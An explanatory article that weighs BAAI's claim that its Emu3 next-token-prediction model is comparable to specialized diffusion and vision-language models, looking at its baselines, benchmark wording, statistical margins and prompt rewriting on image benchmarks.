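# How Emu3 compared with specialized image, video and vision-language models

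## What Emu3 is and which kinds of model it was measured against

Emu3 is a family of AI models that handle text, images and video. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a Chinese research institute, built it and described it in a preprint by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Emu3*. The main models each have 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Emu3 uses next-token prediction to produce text, generate images and video, and answer questions about images, which was unusual in 2024. In this method, which is also used by language models such as those behind ChatGPT, a model learns to predict each item in a sequence from the items before it. Most systems that generated images or video used other methods, and most that answered questions about images relied on a separately trained image network.

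BAAI claimed that this one method could perform about as well as specialized models, meaning models built for a single kind of task. When a paper on Emu3 appeared in *Nature* in early 2026, press reports quoted the journal's editors as calling its performance comparable to that of specialized approaches. The strength of BAAI's claim depends on which specialized models it chose for comparison and on what "Emu3" refers to in a given score, which is not always straightforward.

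### Turning pictures into tokens

A token is one item from a fixed list of symbols, such as a word or a piece of a word in text. Pictures have no such list, so Emu3 needs a second network, the vision tokenizer, to turn images and video into tokens and back.

According to the preprint, the tokenizer's list (its "codebook") has 32,768 entries. The tokenizer shrinks a picture eightfold in each direction, so a 512 × 512 pixel image becomes a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 tokens, each standing for a patch of roughly 8 × 8 pixels. It also compresses video fourfold in time, so four frames of that size become 4,096 tokens, the same number as a single still image.

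This is heavy compression. Picking one entry out of 32,768 takes 15 bits, so 4,096 tokens hold about 7.7 kilobytes. The raw pixels of the same image take about 786 kilobytes, a hundred times as much, and for a four-frame clip the ratio is about four hundred. Some detail has to go. Wang and colleagues measured the loss on 3,172 videos from the stock-footage site Pexels, encoding and decoding each one and comparing the result with the original. At 512 × 512 the peak signal-to-noise ratio was 22.69 decibels, which works out to a typical error of about 19 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. On a structural similarity index where 1 means a perfect copy, the score was 0.690. The main network works only with tokens, so this loss limits how faithful its pictures can be before any question of how well it predicts. (These figures are for video. Still images, which do not have to share their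 tokens among four frames, probably fare better.)

BAAI built Emu3's tokenizer from an existing image tokenizer, SBER-MoVQGAN. It added layers that work across time and trained the result on public collections of images and videos.

### One image through the training sequence

The main network is a 32-layer Transformer, the design that nearly all modern language models share. Wang and colleagues kept the structure of established models such as Meta's Llama 2. Their main change was to expand the vocabulary to include vision tokens, which make up a little under a fifth of its 184,622 entries.

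Suppose the training data contain a photograph captioned "a red bicycle leaning on a brick wall". BAAI's software rescales the photograph to an area near 512 × 512 pixels, and the tokenizer converts it into about 4,096 tokens. The software then puts the caption and image into one sequence. The sequence starts with a beginning marker and the caption as text tokens, followed by a marker that opens the visual input, the resolution in plain text, and a marker that opens the vision tokens. The vision tokens are next, with line-break markers between rows, and the sequence ends with markers that close the image and the sequence itself. A video has the same layout, but the plain text also gives the frame rate and duration, and additional markers separate the frames.

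At every position the network outputs a probability for each symbol in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gave the true next token a low probability:

L = −Σᵢ wᵢ · log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i. The weight wᵢ is 1 for text tokens and 0.5 for vision tokens. Vision tokens get less weight because a picture has far more tokens than its caption, and they would otherwise dominate the training.

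When the caption comes before the picture, the network has to predict a picture from a description. In part of the data, BAAI put the caption after the picture, so the network has to predict the description instead. The loss is the same in both cases. The method does nothing else to unify the two tasks, which makes it quite a bit simpler than the rival designs.

When Emu3 generates an image, the user's prompt takes the place of the caption. The software draws one vision token at a time from the predicted probabilities and appends it to the sequence until the grid is full. The tokenizer then decodes the grid into pixels. The sample code in BAAI's *Emu3* repository runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with a list of unwanted traits such as low resolution and bad anatomy, and pushes the probabilities away from the second result. This technique, classifier-free guidance,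 comes from diffusion models, although Emu3 itself has no diffusion network.

### The rival designs

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image or video appears. Developers train it by adding noise to real pictures and having the network remove it. BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun, compared the process to the reverse of ink dispersing in water in an interview Geopolitechs published in English as *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. A diffusion model reworks the whole picture at every step, whereas Emu3 generates one patch at a time and does not revise earlier ones. Diffusion models also usually get the prompt through a separate text encoder, a network that turns the words into numbers the generator can use. In Emu3, the prompt is the earlier part of the same sequence as the image patches.

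For images, the main baseline, or model used for comparison, was SDXL, a 2023 member of the Stable Diffusion series. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a latent diffusion model, meaning that it removes noise from a compressed version of the picture. SDXL therefore has its own network for compressing and restoring pictures, much as Emu3 does, but its compressed pictures consist of continuous numbers, while Emu3's consist of symbols from a list. *DLSF* (2025), a paper on image synthesis, also describes a second diffusion step in SDXL that refines the finished image.

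Open-Sora 1.2, an open-source video diffusion model, was the main baseline for video. The project reached version 1.2 by June 2024, according to *The Dawn of Video Generation* (2024), and its model compressed video 8 × 8 in space and fourfold in time, the same ratios as Emu3's tokenizer. Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Open-Sora* that the developers started from the weights of PixArt-α, an image diffusion model, and added attention layers that relate each spot in a frame to the same spot in other frames. These layers increased the network from 580 million parameters to 1.1 billion, about a seventh of Emu3's size.

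Diffusion models of this sort generate images but don't answer questions about them, so Emu3 had to be compared with a different kind of model on that task. In 2024 this was usually an encoder-based vision-language model, which joins a language model to a separately pretrained image encoder, most often CLIP. CLIP was trained to match images with their text on a huge number of image-text pairs, and in the process it learned to represent much of an image's content as numbers. A small connecting network converts those numbers into a form that the language model can take as input alongside the words of a question. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that a simple fully connected network did this surprisingly well.

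The baseline of this kind was LLaVA-1.6-7B, a successor to the model in that paper, which its developers also call LLaVA-NeXT. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-NeXT*, give the sizes of its parts: 303.5 million parameters for the image encoder, 21 million for the connector and 6.74 billion for the language model, Vicuna. They trained the connector alone on 558,000 samples and then the full model on 760,000 more, which took about 20 hours on eight processors. That figure leaves out most of the computation, because the image encoder and language model were already trained, so it isn't directly comparable to training an 8-billion-parameter network from scratch. A later LLaVA post (2024) on design choices likewise attributes the knowledge in both parts to the data and computation used in their earlier training. LLaVA-1.6 can generate text but not images.

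Wang and colleagues also tabulate many other systems, including closed ones such as OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 and the video generator Kling. Their opening comparison uses SDXL, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Open-Sora 1.2, which they describe as open-source flagship models. BAAI names the same three in its repository.

In the Geopolitechs interview, Huang grants that an architecture made for a single problem can work quite well, but objects that a collection of such architectures, each with its own patches, is not general intelligence. On that view, Emu3 only has to come close enough to the specialized models that its simpler method looks more promising.

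### Shared pretraining, then separate fine-tuning

BAAI pretrained Emu3 in two stages. The first used only text and images, with a context length (the longest sequence the network can take in) of 5,120 tokens, enough for one 512 × 512 image and about a thousand tokens of text. The second stage added video and raised the context length to 131,072 tokens. The preprint gives Emu3's native video format as five seconds at 24 frames per second, which is 120 frames, or 30 groups of four. At 4,096 tokens per group, a single clip takes 122,880 tokens, nearly the full context length.

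"From scratch" is accurate for the weights of the main network, which did not begin as a language model or contain CLIP. It is less accurate for the data, because vision-language models of the older sort generated much of the text from which Emu3 learned to connect words and pictures. BAAI's researchers used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can describe pictures, to help produce about a million image-caption pairs. They fine-tuned their earlier model, Emu2, on those pairs and used it to caption the rest of the filtered images. They then built another captioning model from that one to describe the videos.

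After pretraining, BAAI trained separate versions of Emu3 for different tasks. For generation, it first continued training on high-quality images and videos, counting only errors on vision tokens. It raised the image resolution from 512 to 720 pixels, which nearly doubled the number of tokens in a square image, to 8,100. It then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. For each prompt, the quality-tuned model produced eight to ten candidates, and three people rated them for looks and fidelity to the prompt. The best and worst candidates formed the pair.

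For image understanding, BAAI started again from the pretrained model and trained it on images followed by text, mixed with plain text, this time ignoring the errors on vision tokens. It then fine-tuned the model on question-answer pairs from the data for LLaVA-OneVision, a newer model in the same family as the baseline Emu3 was compared with. In this last step, larger images kept their original resolution, up to 1024 × 1024 pixels.

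The results come from several sets of weights, although the preprint's abstract describes training "a single transformer", which is true of pretraining. BAAI's list of *Emu3* releases has three separate 8-billion-parameter models and a 0.3-billion-parameter tokenizer. Emu3-Gen makes pictures, Emu3-Chat answers questions about them, and Emu3-Stage1 is the model after the first pretraining stage, before any video. A copy of BAAI's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, *Emu3*, describes Gen and Chat as "post training models separately" for generation and understanding. The preprint also scores the image generator both before and after DPO, so at least three sets of weights are behind the published scores. The video scores also depend on two additional networks, which steadied and sharpened the clips before BAAI scored them.

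| What Wang and colleagues scored | Version of Emu3 | Main baseline | Baseline's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making images | Fine-tuned for generation, with and without DPO | SDXL | Latent diffusion |
| Answering questions about images | Fine-tuned for understanding | LLaVA-1.6-7B | CLIP encoder joined to a language model |
| Making video | Fine-tuned for generation, plus two post-processing networks | Open-Sora 1.2 | Video diffusion |

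I would not call this a trick, since fine-tuning is normal practice and the versions share an architecture, a tokenizer and their pretraining.

Emu3 tests whether one training method and one pretrained base can support image, video and vision-language tasks. This is a weaker claim than that one finished model can do all three at the reported level. BAAI also offers separate models for the successor, Emu3.5. One is a general model, and the other is *Emu3.5*-Image, which BAAI recommends for the best quality on single images.

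### Dates and sources

The *Emu3* preprint went online on 27 September 2024, and BAAI released the Gen and Chat weights the same month. Xinhua's *Chinese developer launches multimodal model unifying video, image, text* (2024) dates the formal launch to 21 October. The *Nature* paper came out on 29 January 2026, Beijing time. Peking University's *PKU Publishes 6 Papers in Top Journals within 48 Hours* (2026) places it within 28 and 29 January, but other accounts, including Geopolitechs, date it to February.

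Huang said that the work in *Nature* was completed in 2024 on the initial version of Emu3, so "comparable" in a 2026 headline refers to a model from 2024. *Emu3.5* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presented BAAI's successor model on 30 October 2025, three months before the *Nature* paper appeared.

The figures here for Emu3's tokenizer, architecture and training come from the preprint, except the sizes of the released models, which come from BAAI's listings. Press and university reports of the *Nature* article supply its date, its general claim and Huang's account of when the work was done. They also mention a robot-control test that is not in the preprint.

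## What "comparable to specialized approaches" can mean

Press reports said *Nature*'s editors called Emu3 comparable to specialized approaches, but those are probably not the editors' exact words. The editors' English seems to have been translated into Chinese and back, which can change a claim like this considerably. For example, the Chinese word *xiangdang* can be translated as "comparable", "equivalent" or "on a par", and a term for a technical route can become "approach" or "method".

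晋 (2026), in *以统一架构让AI学会“接龙” 我科学家为人工智能打造“通用大脑*, a Chinese account of the remark in the national newspaper Guangming Daily, reports only that the editors thought Emu3 important for building scalable, unified systems that handle several kinds of data. The article doesn't compare Emu3 with other models, so it doesn't clarify the remark's wording.

The editors also did not test Emu3. They summarize what a paper reports and why it matters, so their remark can be no stronger than the comparisons BAAI ran. BAAI described those comparisons in several ways, some much bolder than others.

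### BAAI's descriptions of the result

The *Emu3* preprint uses its boldest wording at the front. The abstract says Emu3 "outperforms several well-established task-specific models" in both generation and perception, "surpassing flagship models such as SDXL and LLaVA-1.6". According to a caption on the next page, Emu3 beats those two models and Open-Sora 1.2. The phrase "state-of-the-art", which normally means the best result anyone has achieved, also appears several times.

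The paper's wording is milder after the abstract. Wang and colleagues write in the abstract that Emu3 surpasses LLaVA-1.6, but in the introduction that it "competes with" that model. In the results section, they call the image generator "comparable to state-of-the-art diffusion-based models" and put it "on par with" DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v5.2 in human ratings. For video, they concede that Emu3 "falls short of the most advanced proprietary models such as Kling and Gen-3" and claim a lead over most open-source models.

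The wording of these comparisons doesn't follow the size of the gaps. On DPG-Bench, which tests how well image generators follow long prompts, Emu3 scored 1.9 points below DALL-E 3, and Wang and colleagues called the two comparable. On the video benchmark VBench, they counted 0.9 points below Kling as falling short and 1.2 points above Open-Sora 1.2 as a win. A point on one benchmark isn't equivalent to a point on the other, so these judgments don't contradict each other, but they do suggest that Wang and colleagues had no fixed threshold for calling two models comparable.

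BAAI's publicity followed the abstract. CGTN (2024) quoted the institute's director, Wang Zhongyuan, on "state-of-the-art performance across multimodal tasks" and repeated the claim about several well-established models. Science and Technology Daily's story on the *Emu3* launch claimed more broadly that the model had an advantage over other open-source models in all three kinds of task. It omitted the qualifiers "several", used in the abstract, and "majority", used for the video results.

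By 2026 some of the wording was more modest. The preprint's subtitle was *Next-Token Prediction is All You Need*, while Geopolitechs gives the *Nature* paper's title as "Multimodal learning with next-token prediction for large multimodal models". But Huang Tiejun, BAAI's chairman, said in the interview on the same site that a model of this type could achieve "flagship-level performance in both perception and generation tasks". In the preprint, "flagship" refers to the three main baselines. If Huang meant the same thing, he was claiming that Emu3 reached the level of particular models from 2023 and the first half of 2024. A reader in 2026 would more likely take the phrase to mean the best models on sale that year.

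Huang added that a version of Emu3 adapted to control robots did as well as purpose-built robotics models on CALVIN, a robotic manipulation benchmark. The editors were commenting on the *Nature* article, so their remark may be based partly on evidence that isn't in the preprint.

Two other descriptions are stronger than the editors' remark as reported, because they compare Emu3 with the best specialized models rather than with specialized models in general. Geopolitechs, introducing the interview, puts Emu3 at a level "comparable to specialized state-of-the-art models". Peking University, where Huang is a professor, wrote that Emu3 "rivals advanced specialized systems".

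### Five possible meanings

"Comparable to specialized approaches" can mean that Emu3 scored higher than a particular well-known model. BAAI's abstract makes this claim, and it is easy to check. A famous baseline is a reasonable choice because readers know it, its weights are often public, and other researchers have already published its scores. But a model usually takes time to become famous, and by then a better one may have replaced it. Outscoring SDXL therefore shows how Emu3 compares with the rest of the field only if SDXL was still among the best models.

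"Comparable" could also mean that Emu3 falls within the range of established specialized models, ahead of some and behind others. Its fifth place among the fourteen systems in BAAI's video table fits this meaning. Earlier models that generated images by next-token prediction had not always met this standard. On GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the objects, colors and positions in the prompt, two of them, Chameleon and LlamaGen, scored below every diffusion model in the *Emu3* preprint's table. But the range can be wide, and a model near the bottom still falls within it.

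A third meaning, probably the one many readers assume, is that Emu3 equaled the best specialized model of the day. BAAI's own results show that it did not do so in video, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, or on the image benchmarks, where some newer diffusion models scored higher.

A statistician might instead call Emu3 "comparable" to a baseline if it was worse by no more than a margin chosen in advance. This is the most exact use of the word when only the finished models matter.

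The last meaning concerns methods rather than finished models. In a matched comparison, two methods get the same data, model size and computation, so any difference in scores comes from the method. BAAI's comparisons of Emu3 with its three main baselines were not matched. For instance, Emu3 is about seven times the size of Open-Sora 1.2, so its higher score could come from size, data or next-token prediction itself. For the same reason, a lower score would not have shown that next-token prediction was the worse method.

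A model can be comparable in one of these senses but not another. It can beat SDXL and still be far behind the best models. Two methods can also tie in a matched comparison when both produce poor models because the researchers only had the budget to train small ones.

### Choosing a margin

Medical researchers have a standard rule for deciding whether a new treatment is acceptably close to an existing one, which they call non-inferiority. It applies equally well to benchmark scores. Let d be the new model's score minus the baseline's, and let Δ be the largest loss that the researchers are willing to accept. They choose Δ before seeing the results. They then calculate a confidence interval for d, a range of values that are reasonably consistent with the data, and look at its lower end, L. The new model is non-inferior if

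L > −Δ

In other words, even a pessimistic reading of the data has to keep the loss smaller than the margin.

Suppose a baseline answers 70 percent of a benchmark's questions correctly and a new model answers 69 percent, so that d is −1 percentage point. The researchers have chosen a margin of 3 points. If there are n questions and the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the lower end of the 95 percent interval is

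L = d − 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / n + 0.69 × 0.31 / n)

with d written as −0.01. The verdict then depends on how many questions there are, even though the scores never change.

| Questions | 95 percent interval for the difference, in points | Non-inferior with a 3-point margin? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −5.0 to +3.0 | No |
| 10,000 | −2.3 to +0.3 | Yes |
| 20,000 | −1.9 to −0.1 | Yes |

With 1,000 questions, the new model fails because the data are consistent with a loss of 5 points, more than the researchers agreed to accept. The interval also includes zero, but the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that the models are comparable. With 20,000 questions, the whole interval is below zero, so the new model is almost certainly a little worse. It still passes because the loss is smaller than the margin the researchers agreed to accept. If that margin were 2 points, the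 new model would fail with 10,000 questions.

The *Emu3* preprint states no margin, and its tables give scores without confidence intervals. Comparing two models question by question usually gives a narrower interval than the formula above, but it requires the individual results. For the image benchmarks, Wang and colleagues took the rival models' scores from earlier papers, so readers can compare only the overall scores.

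Sample size is a particular concern for the human ratings behind "on par with DALL-E 3", because 100 prompts, each judged by three people, are not many for showing that two models perform equally well. If the judgments had been pass-or-fail, at the rates in the example, the interval would extend about 13 points either side of the measured difference. BAAI's raters instead scored quality and fidelity to the prompt, so that figure doesn't apply directly, and the true uncertainty may well be smaller.

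Like most papers on image and video generators, the preprint doesn't state a margin. Without one, readers must decide for themselves how large a loss still counts as "comparable", and the answer reasonably depends on what they want. Doctors may accept a slightly less effective drug if it has fewer side effects. Similarly, someone who shares Huang's hope for one general method could accept a loss of several points in exchange for a simpler design, but a company choosing an image generator for its customers has little reason to do so.

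### Comparable at what date?

The baselines varied considerably in age when BAAI published its preprint in September 2024, and all of them were old by the time *Nature* published the paper in January 2026.

| Model | Date | Months before the preprint | Months before the *Nature* paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | July 2023 | 14 | 30 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | January 2024 | 8 | 24 |
| Open-Sora 1.2 | June 2024 | 3 | 19 |
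| Kling, the version BAAI listed | July 2024 | 2 | 18 |
| CogVideoX | August 2024 | 1 | 17 |

The image baseline is the weakest choice on this count. Wang and colleagues call SDXL "the flagship Stable Diffusion model", but its successor, Stable Diffusion 3, was already out. BAAI included the newer model in the paper's tables, where a version of it scored higher than Emu3 on both GenEval and DPG-Bench, but left it out of the headline comparison.

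In image understanding, the *Emu3* results table omits LLaVA-OneVision, a newer rival released in August 2024. BAAI knew of it, because it had fine-tuned Emu3 on some of that model's data. None of the nine encoder-based models in the table is newer than about April 2024. A month or two may have been too little time to add another model, but "comparable" here means comparable to models from the previous winter and spring.

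The video comparison was the most up to date of the three. CogVideoX was a month old, and the table also included leading commercial systems from that summer. This is probably why BAAI's wording is most modest for video.

If Emu3 had appeared in the summer of 2023, its image scores would have put it ahead of SDXL, the best-known open model then. When the preprint came out in September 2024, the same scores put it among the established diffusion models but behind the newest. The preprint can't be used to compare Emu3 with the leading models of January 2026, when the paper was published, because those models did not exist when BAAI ran its tests. According to Huang, the published work was finished in 2024, so the paper does not cover a newer model despite the sixteen months between preprint and publication.

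By then, BAAI was comparing its work with a much more recent rival than it had for Emu3. When it released Emu3.5 in October 2025, it compared the new model's images with those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and again described the performance as "comparable".

In May 2026, after the *Nature* paper, the Chinese company Zhixiang Weilai released HiDream-O1-Image, which, like Emu3, has 8 billion parameters. It became the top open model on the image leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ahead of Qwen Image and FLUX.2 dev, according to 雷峰网's *文生图开源第一易主，但 HiDream-O1-Image 为什么褒贬不一？*. It was also the only open model in the top ten. None of these models appears in the Emu3 preprint, and a good score against SDXL gives almost no idea of how Emu3 would compare with them.

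### What the editors' remark supports

The phrase "comparable to specialized approaches" most plausibly means that Emu3 performed within the range of established specialized models. This is an interpretation, and the sentence containing the phrase has probably been translated twice.

"Specialized approaches" names a class of methods, not the best model that each method has produced. The *Emu3* preprint opens by contrasting next-token prediction with diffusion models and "compositional approaches", such as a language model joined to CLIP. BAAI's researchers drew the same contrast in Guangming Daily in 2026, where 晋 reports that they described most earlier systems as combinations of specialized tools, with separate models for understanding and for generation.

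BAAI's leadership interpreted the publication the same way. *对话智源王仲远：视频生成不等于世界模型* (董, 2026) quotes Wang Zhongyuan as saying that it represented academic recognition of the institute's "technical route". Wang had good reason to claim a victory over rival products, but he talked about a method instead. This is weak evidence about what the editors meant, since Wang was not one of them.

The remark is also consistent with BAAI's claim that Emu3 beat SDXL and LLaVA-1.6, but it doesn't depend on that claim. Emu3 could have lost narrowly to both and still been comparable to specialized models as a group.

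The editors' remark, as reported, does not support the idea that Emu3 equaled the best specialized models. It contains no word such as "leading" or "state-of-the-art", and it gives no margin. If an editor writing in January 2026 had meant the best models, they would have had to mean either those of 2024, two of which BAAI had conceded were ahead of Emu3 in video, or those of 2026, with which the preprint has no comparison. The editors may have written something stronger that the translations lost, and Geopolitechs did describe the paper in stronger terms, but the preprint's results would not support a stronger remark.

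One objection to this reading is that if "approaches" means methods, the editors were saying that one method is as good as another, which only a matched comparison could show. Whether that is right depends on what "comparable" requires. If a method only has to be capable of producing a model as good as the usual specialized ones, a single example is enough, however much data and computation its training took, and Emu3 would be such an example if its scores hold up. But if the method has to produce an equally good model from the same data and computation, BAAI's scores against SDXL, LLaVA-1.6 and Open-Sora 1.2 can't establish that it does, however high they are.

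The first claim is much easier to defend, but it was still worth publishing because many researchers in 2024 doubted that next-token prediction could produce competitive images and video at all. It still takes some work to meet, because Emu3 has to reach the range of specialized models in each of image generation, image understanding and video. A good result in one would not make up for a poor one in another.

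## Image generation: Emu3 against diffusion models

In the *Emu3* preprint, BAAI claims its model outperforms SDXL in a human evaluation and on four public benchmarks: MSCOCO-30K, GenEval, T2I-CompBench and DPG-Bench. Emu3 has a clear lead only on DPG-Bench. On GenEval and most of T2I-CompBench, it leads only when GPT-4V rewrites the test prompts. On MSCOCO-30K, its lead depends on small differences in one kind of score.

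### How the four benchmarks score an image

MSCOCO is a collection of everyday photographs with captions. For MSCOCO-30K, researchers give a generator 30,000 of the captions and compare its images with the real photographs. One result is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the two sets of images as wholes. An image-recognition network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and FID measures how differently the features are distributed in the two sets:

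FID = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

Here μᵣ and μ₉ are the average features of the real and generated images. Σᵣ and Σ₉ are their covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. A lower FID is better, and two identical sets score zero. FID doesn't measure whether an image matches its caption. A generator also scores worse if its images are too alike, or glossier than ordinary photographs, even if each one looks good.

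The other MSCOCO scores use CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. CLIP-T measures how similar CLIP's representations of an image and its prompt are, and CLIP-I compares two images. The differences between models' scores tend to be tiny. SD 1.5, an early Stable Diffusion model, has a CLIP-T score only 0.018 below that of the far more capable DALL-E 3. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) also note in *GenOlympiad* that this kind of score does not correlate strongly with human judgment.

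GenEval has 553 short prompts about objects, such as a request for two objects in different colors. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in the image, and software then checks whether the right objects are there in the right number. To check a color, the software removes the background and has CLIP identify the color of what remains. To check a position, it compares the coordinates of the boxes. The overall score is the average pass rate across six categories: one object, two objects, counting, colors, position and color attribution (giving each of two objects its own color).

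T2I-CompBench tests whether an image generator attaches properties to the right objects. The *Emu3* preprint reports the model's results for color, shape and texture. For a prompt with a green bench and a red car, a question-answering model called BLIP-VQA evaluates the bench and the car separately. The score is the product of the probabilities it assigns to "yes" for each object, so a single mistake lowers the score sharply.

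DPG-Bench uses much longer prompts, each describing a scene in detail. Another question-answering model, mPLUG-large, checks the image against a prepared list of questions about the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Scores are out of 100.

The preprint gives these scores. A dash means it has none, and Emu3-DPO is the version after preference tuning.

| Model | FID (lower is better) | CLIP-T | GenEval | Color | Shape | Texture | DPG-Bench |
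|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 9.93 | 0.302 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 63.18 |
| SDXL | – | 0.310 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 74.65 |
| DALL-E 3 | – | 0.320 | 0.67 (rewritten) | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 83.50 |
| SD3 | – | – | 0.74 | – | – | – | 84.08 (Medium version) |
| Emu3, original prompts | 12.8 | 0.313 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 80.60 |
| Emu3, rewritten prompts | – | – | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.74 | – |
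| Emu3-DPO, original prompts | 19.3 | 0.312 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 81.60 |
| Emu3-DPO, rewritten prompts | – | – | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.72 | – |

### Prompt rewriting

With GenEval's original prompts, Emu3 scored 0.54 and SDXL 0.55. SDXL was slightly better at two-object prompts, counting, colors and color attribution, while Emu3 was slightly better at position.

A gap of one point, or 0.01, is too small to mean much. Generators start from random numbers, so the same model gets a slightly different score each time. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates this variation for two diffusion models on GenEval 2, the successor to GenEval. With four images per prompt, the same number BAAI generated for GenEval, the standard error was 0.6 points for one model and 1.2 for the other. If GenEval scores vary by a similar amount, Emu3 and SDXL effectively tied.

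On T2I-CompBench's original prompts, SDXL scored higher than Emu3 on color and shape but lower on texture. PixArt-α, which has 580 million parameters, about a fourteenth as many as Emu3, beat Emu3 on all three, scoring 0.69 on color, 0.56 on shape and 0.70 on texture.

With longer prompts written by GPT-4V, Emu3's GenEval score rose to 0.66, which was 0.01 below DALL-E 3's, and its T2I-CompBench scores passed those of SDXL and PixArt-α in every category. Wang and colleagues say Emu3 handles detailed descriptions better than short ones because it learned largely from detailed captions written by other models. They call the benchmark prompts "too brief to accurately reflect the model's true performance". In rewriting the prompts, BAAI followed OpenAI, which had done the same when it tested DALL-E 3.

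The explanation is plausible, and the DPG-Bench results give it some support. The prompts in that benchmark are already long, and Emu3 beat SDXL on them by six points instead of tying with it.

Rewriting also doesn't make the test easier. Kamath and colleagues point out that the generator receives the new prompt, but the scoring software still checks the image against the original one. Human raters in their study confirmed that rewriting produced more accurate pictures. But it helped diffusion models as well, which is a problem for BAAI's comparison.

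| Model | GenEval, original prompts | GenEval, rewritten prompts | Gain | Gain in human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | 54 | 66 | 12 | – |
| SD3-medium | 69.8 | 79.2 | 9.4 | 10.7 |
| SD3.5-large | 69.6 | 82.5 | 12.9 | 15.8 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 62.9 | 79.6 | 16.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 87.2 | 5.8 | 2.4 |

(Emu3's scores come from the preprint and the rest from Kamath and colleagues, who used a different set of rewritten prompts.)

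Emu3's gain of 12 points is therefore not unusual. Comparing its score on rewritten prompts with a rival's score on the original prompts makes Emu3 look better than it was. Emu3 trails SD3 by 8 points if only Emu3 gets rewritten prompts, but by 20 if neither model does. DALL-E 3 is a fairer comparison because both models were tested with rewritten prompts.

Neither paper reports a score for SDXL with rewritten prompts. Kamath and colleagues left it out of their rewriting test because its developers hadn't trained it with such prompts. SDXL might gain less from rewriting than newer models, since its text encoder is a version of CLIP, which reads only the first 77 tokens of a prompt. That would be a real weakness of SDXL, but nobody has shown it with these scores. BAAI's claim to have beaten SDXL on GenEval compares Emu3 plus GPT-4V with SDXL alone.

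It is harder to say how much of Emu3's gain on GenEval was due to GPT-4V's rewriting of the prompts. About three quarters of the gain came from position, which rose from 0.17 to 0.49, and color attribution, which rose from 0.21 to 0.45. The colors score, which covers single objects, fell by 0.01. Emu3 evidently put objects in the right places much more often when the prompt described the scene in detail. But it still had to draw the scene, and its position score with rewritten prompts was higher than those of DALL-E 3 (0.43) and SD3 (0.33).

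A rewriter can also do much of the reasoning a prompt requires. Hu and colleagues tested two rewriters with the same image model, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5, on very hard prompts. PromptEnhancer-32B raised the score only from 14.9 to 15.1 out of 100, while the language model GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 33.0. On tasks with a hidden calculation, such as drawing 23 dice that add up to 131, GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score from 6.5 to 55.8, presumably because it worked out the answer in advance. GenEval prompts contain no comparable problems to solve, so GPT-4V had less opportunity to help Emu3 in this way.

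The score with rewritten prompts is a reasonable measure of a finished product that includes a prompt rewriter, such as DALL-E 3. The scores without rewriting, 0.54 for Emu3 and 0.55 for SDXL, are better evidence of how the two models compare.

### Results without rewriting

Emu3 did best on DPG-Bench, where it scored 80.6, or 81.6 after preference tuning, against 74.65 for SDXL. It beat seven of the ten diffusion models the preprint lists on this benchmark, though its margin over PixArt-Sigma was only 0.06 points. DALL-E 3, SD3-Medium and Playground v3 scored higher than Emu3, and Playground v3 had the highest score at 87.04.

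Emu3 was particularly good at depicting relations between objects. The preference-tuned version scored 90.61 on questions about them, about the same as DALL-E 3 and ten points above SD3-Medium. Emu3 also scored high for position on GenEval with rewritten prompts. Together, these results suggest that it follows a scene's layout well when the prompt describes it fully.

Part of Emu3's lead over SDXL on DPG-Bench may come from the 77-token limit of SDXL's CLIP text encoders. SDXL doesn't receive any text past that limit, so it can include those details only by chance. Emu3 takes the whole prompt as part of its own sequence. This is a legitimate advantage over SDXL, but not over every diffusion model, since others can use text encoders with higher limits.

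On FID, however, Emu3 scored 12.8, worse than SD 1.5's 9.93 and PixArt-α's 7.32. Of the seven other models with an FID score in the preprint, only Chameleon, an earlier next-token model, did worse. Even BAAI's original Emu, which used a diffusion model to generate images, did better, at 11.6.

I wouldn't read too much into Emu3's FID score on MSCOCO. MSCOCO consists of ordinary snapshots, whereas BAAI selected training images largely for their looks. It used an automatic aesthetic score to filter most of the pretraining images, then averaged three such scores to choose images for fine-tuning. A model trained this way should produce pictures that look less like snapshots, which worsens its FID score. The detail lost in Emu3's tokenizer may also have worsened the score, but the preprint has no test that separates the two causes.

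SDXL has no FID score in the preprint, so BAAI's claim that Emu3 beat it on MSCOCO-30K depends on Emu3's higher scores on CLIP-T (0.313 to 0.310) and CLIP-I (0.689 to 0.674).

### Automatic scores and human judgment

GenEval was a fairly good substitute for human judgment when it appeared in 2023. According to Kamath and colleagues, its results matched human judgments on 83 percent of images, and on 91 percent of those where the raters were unanimous. They repeated the comparison in 2025 with eight image generators. They collected three human judgments for each image, 23,226 in total, and compared the majority vote with the automatic score.

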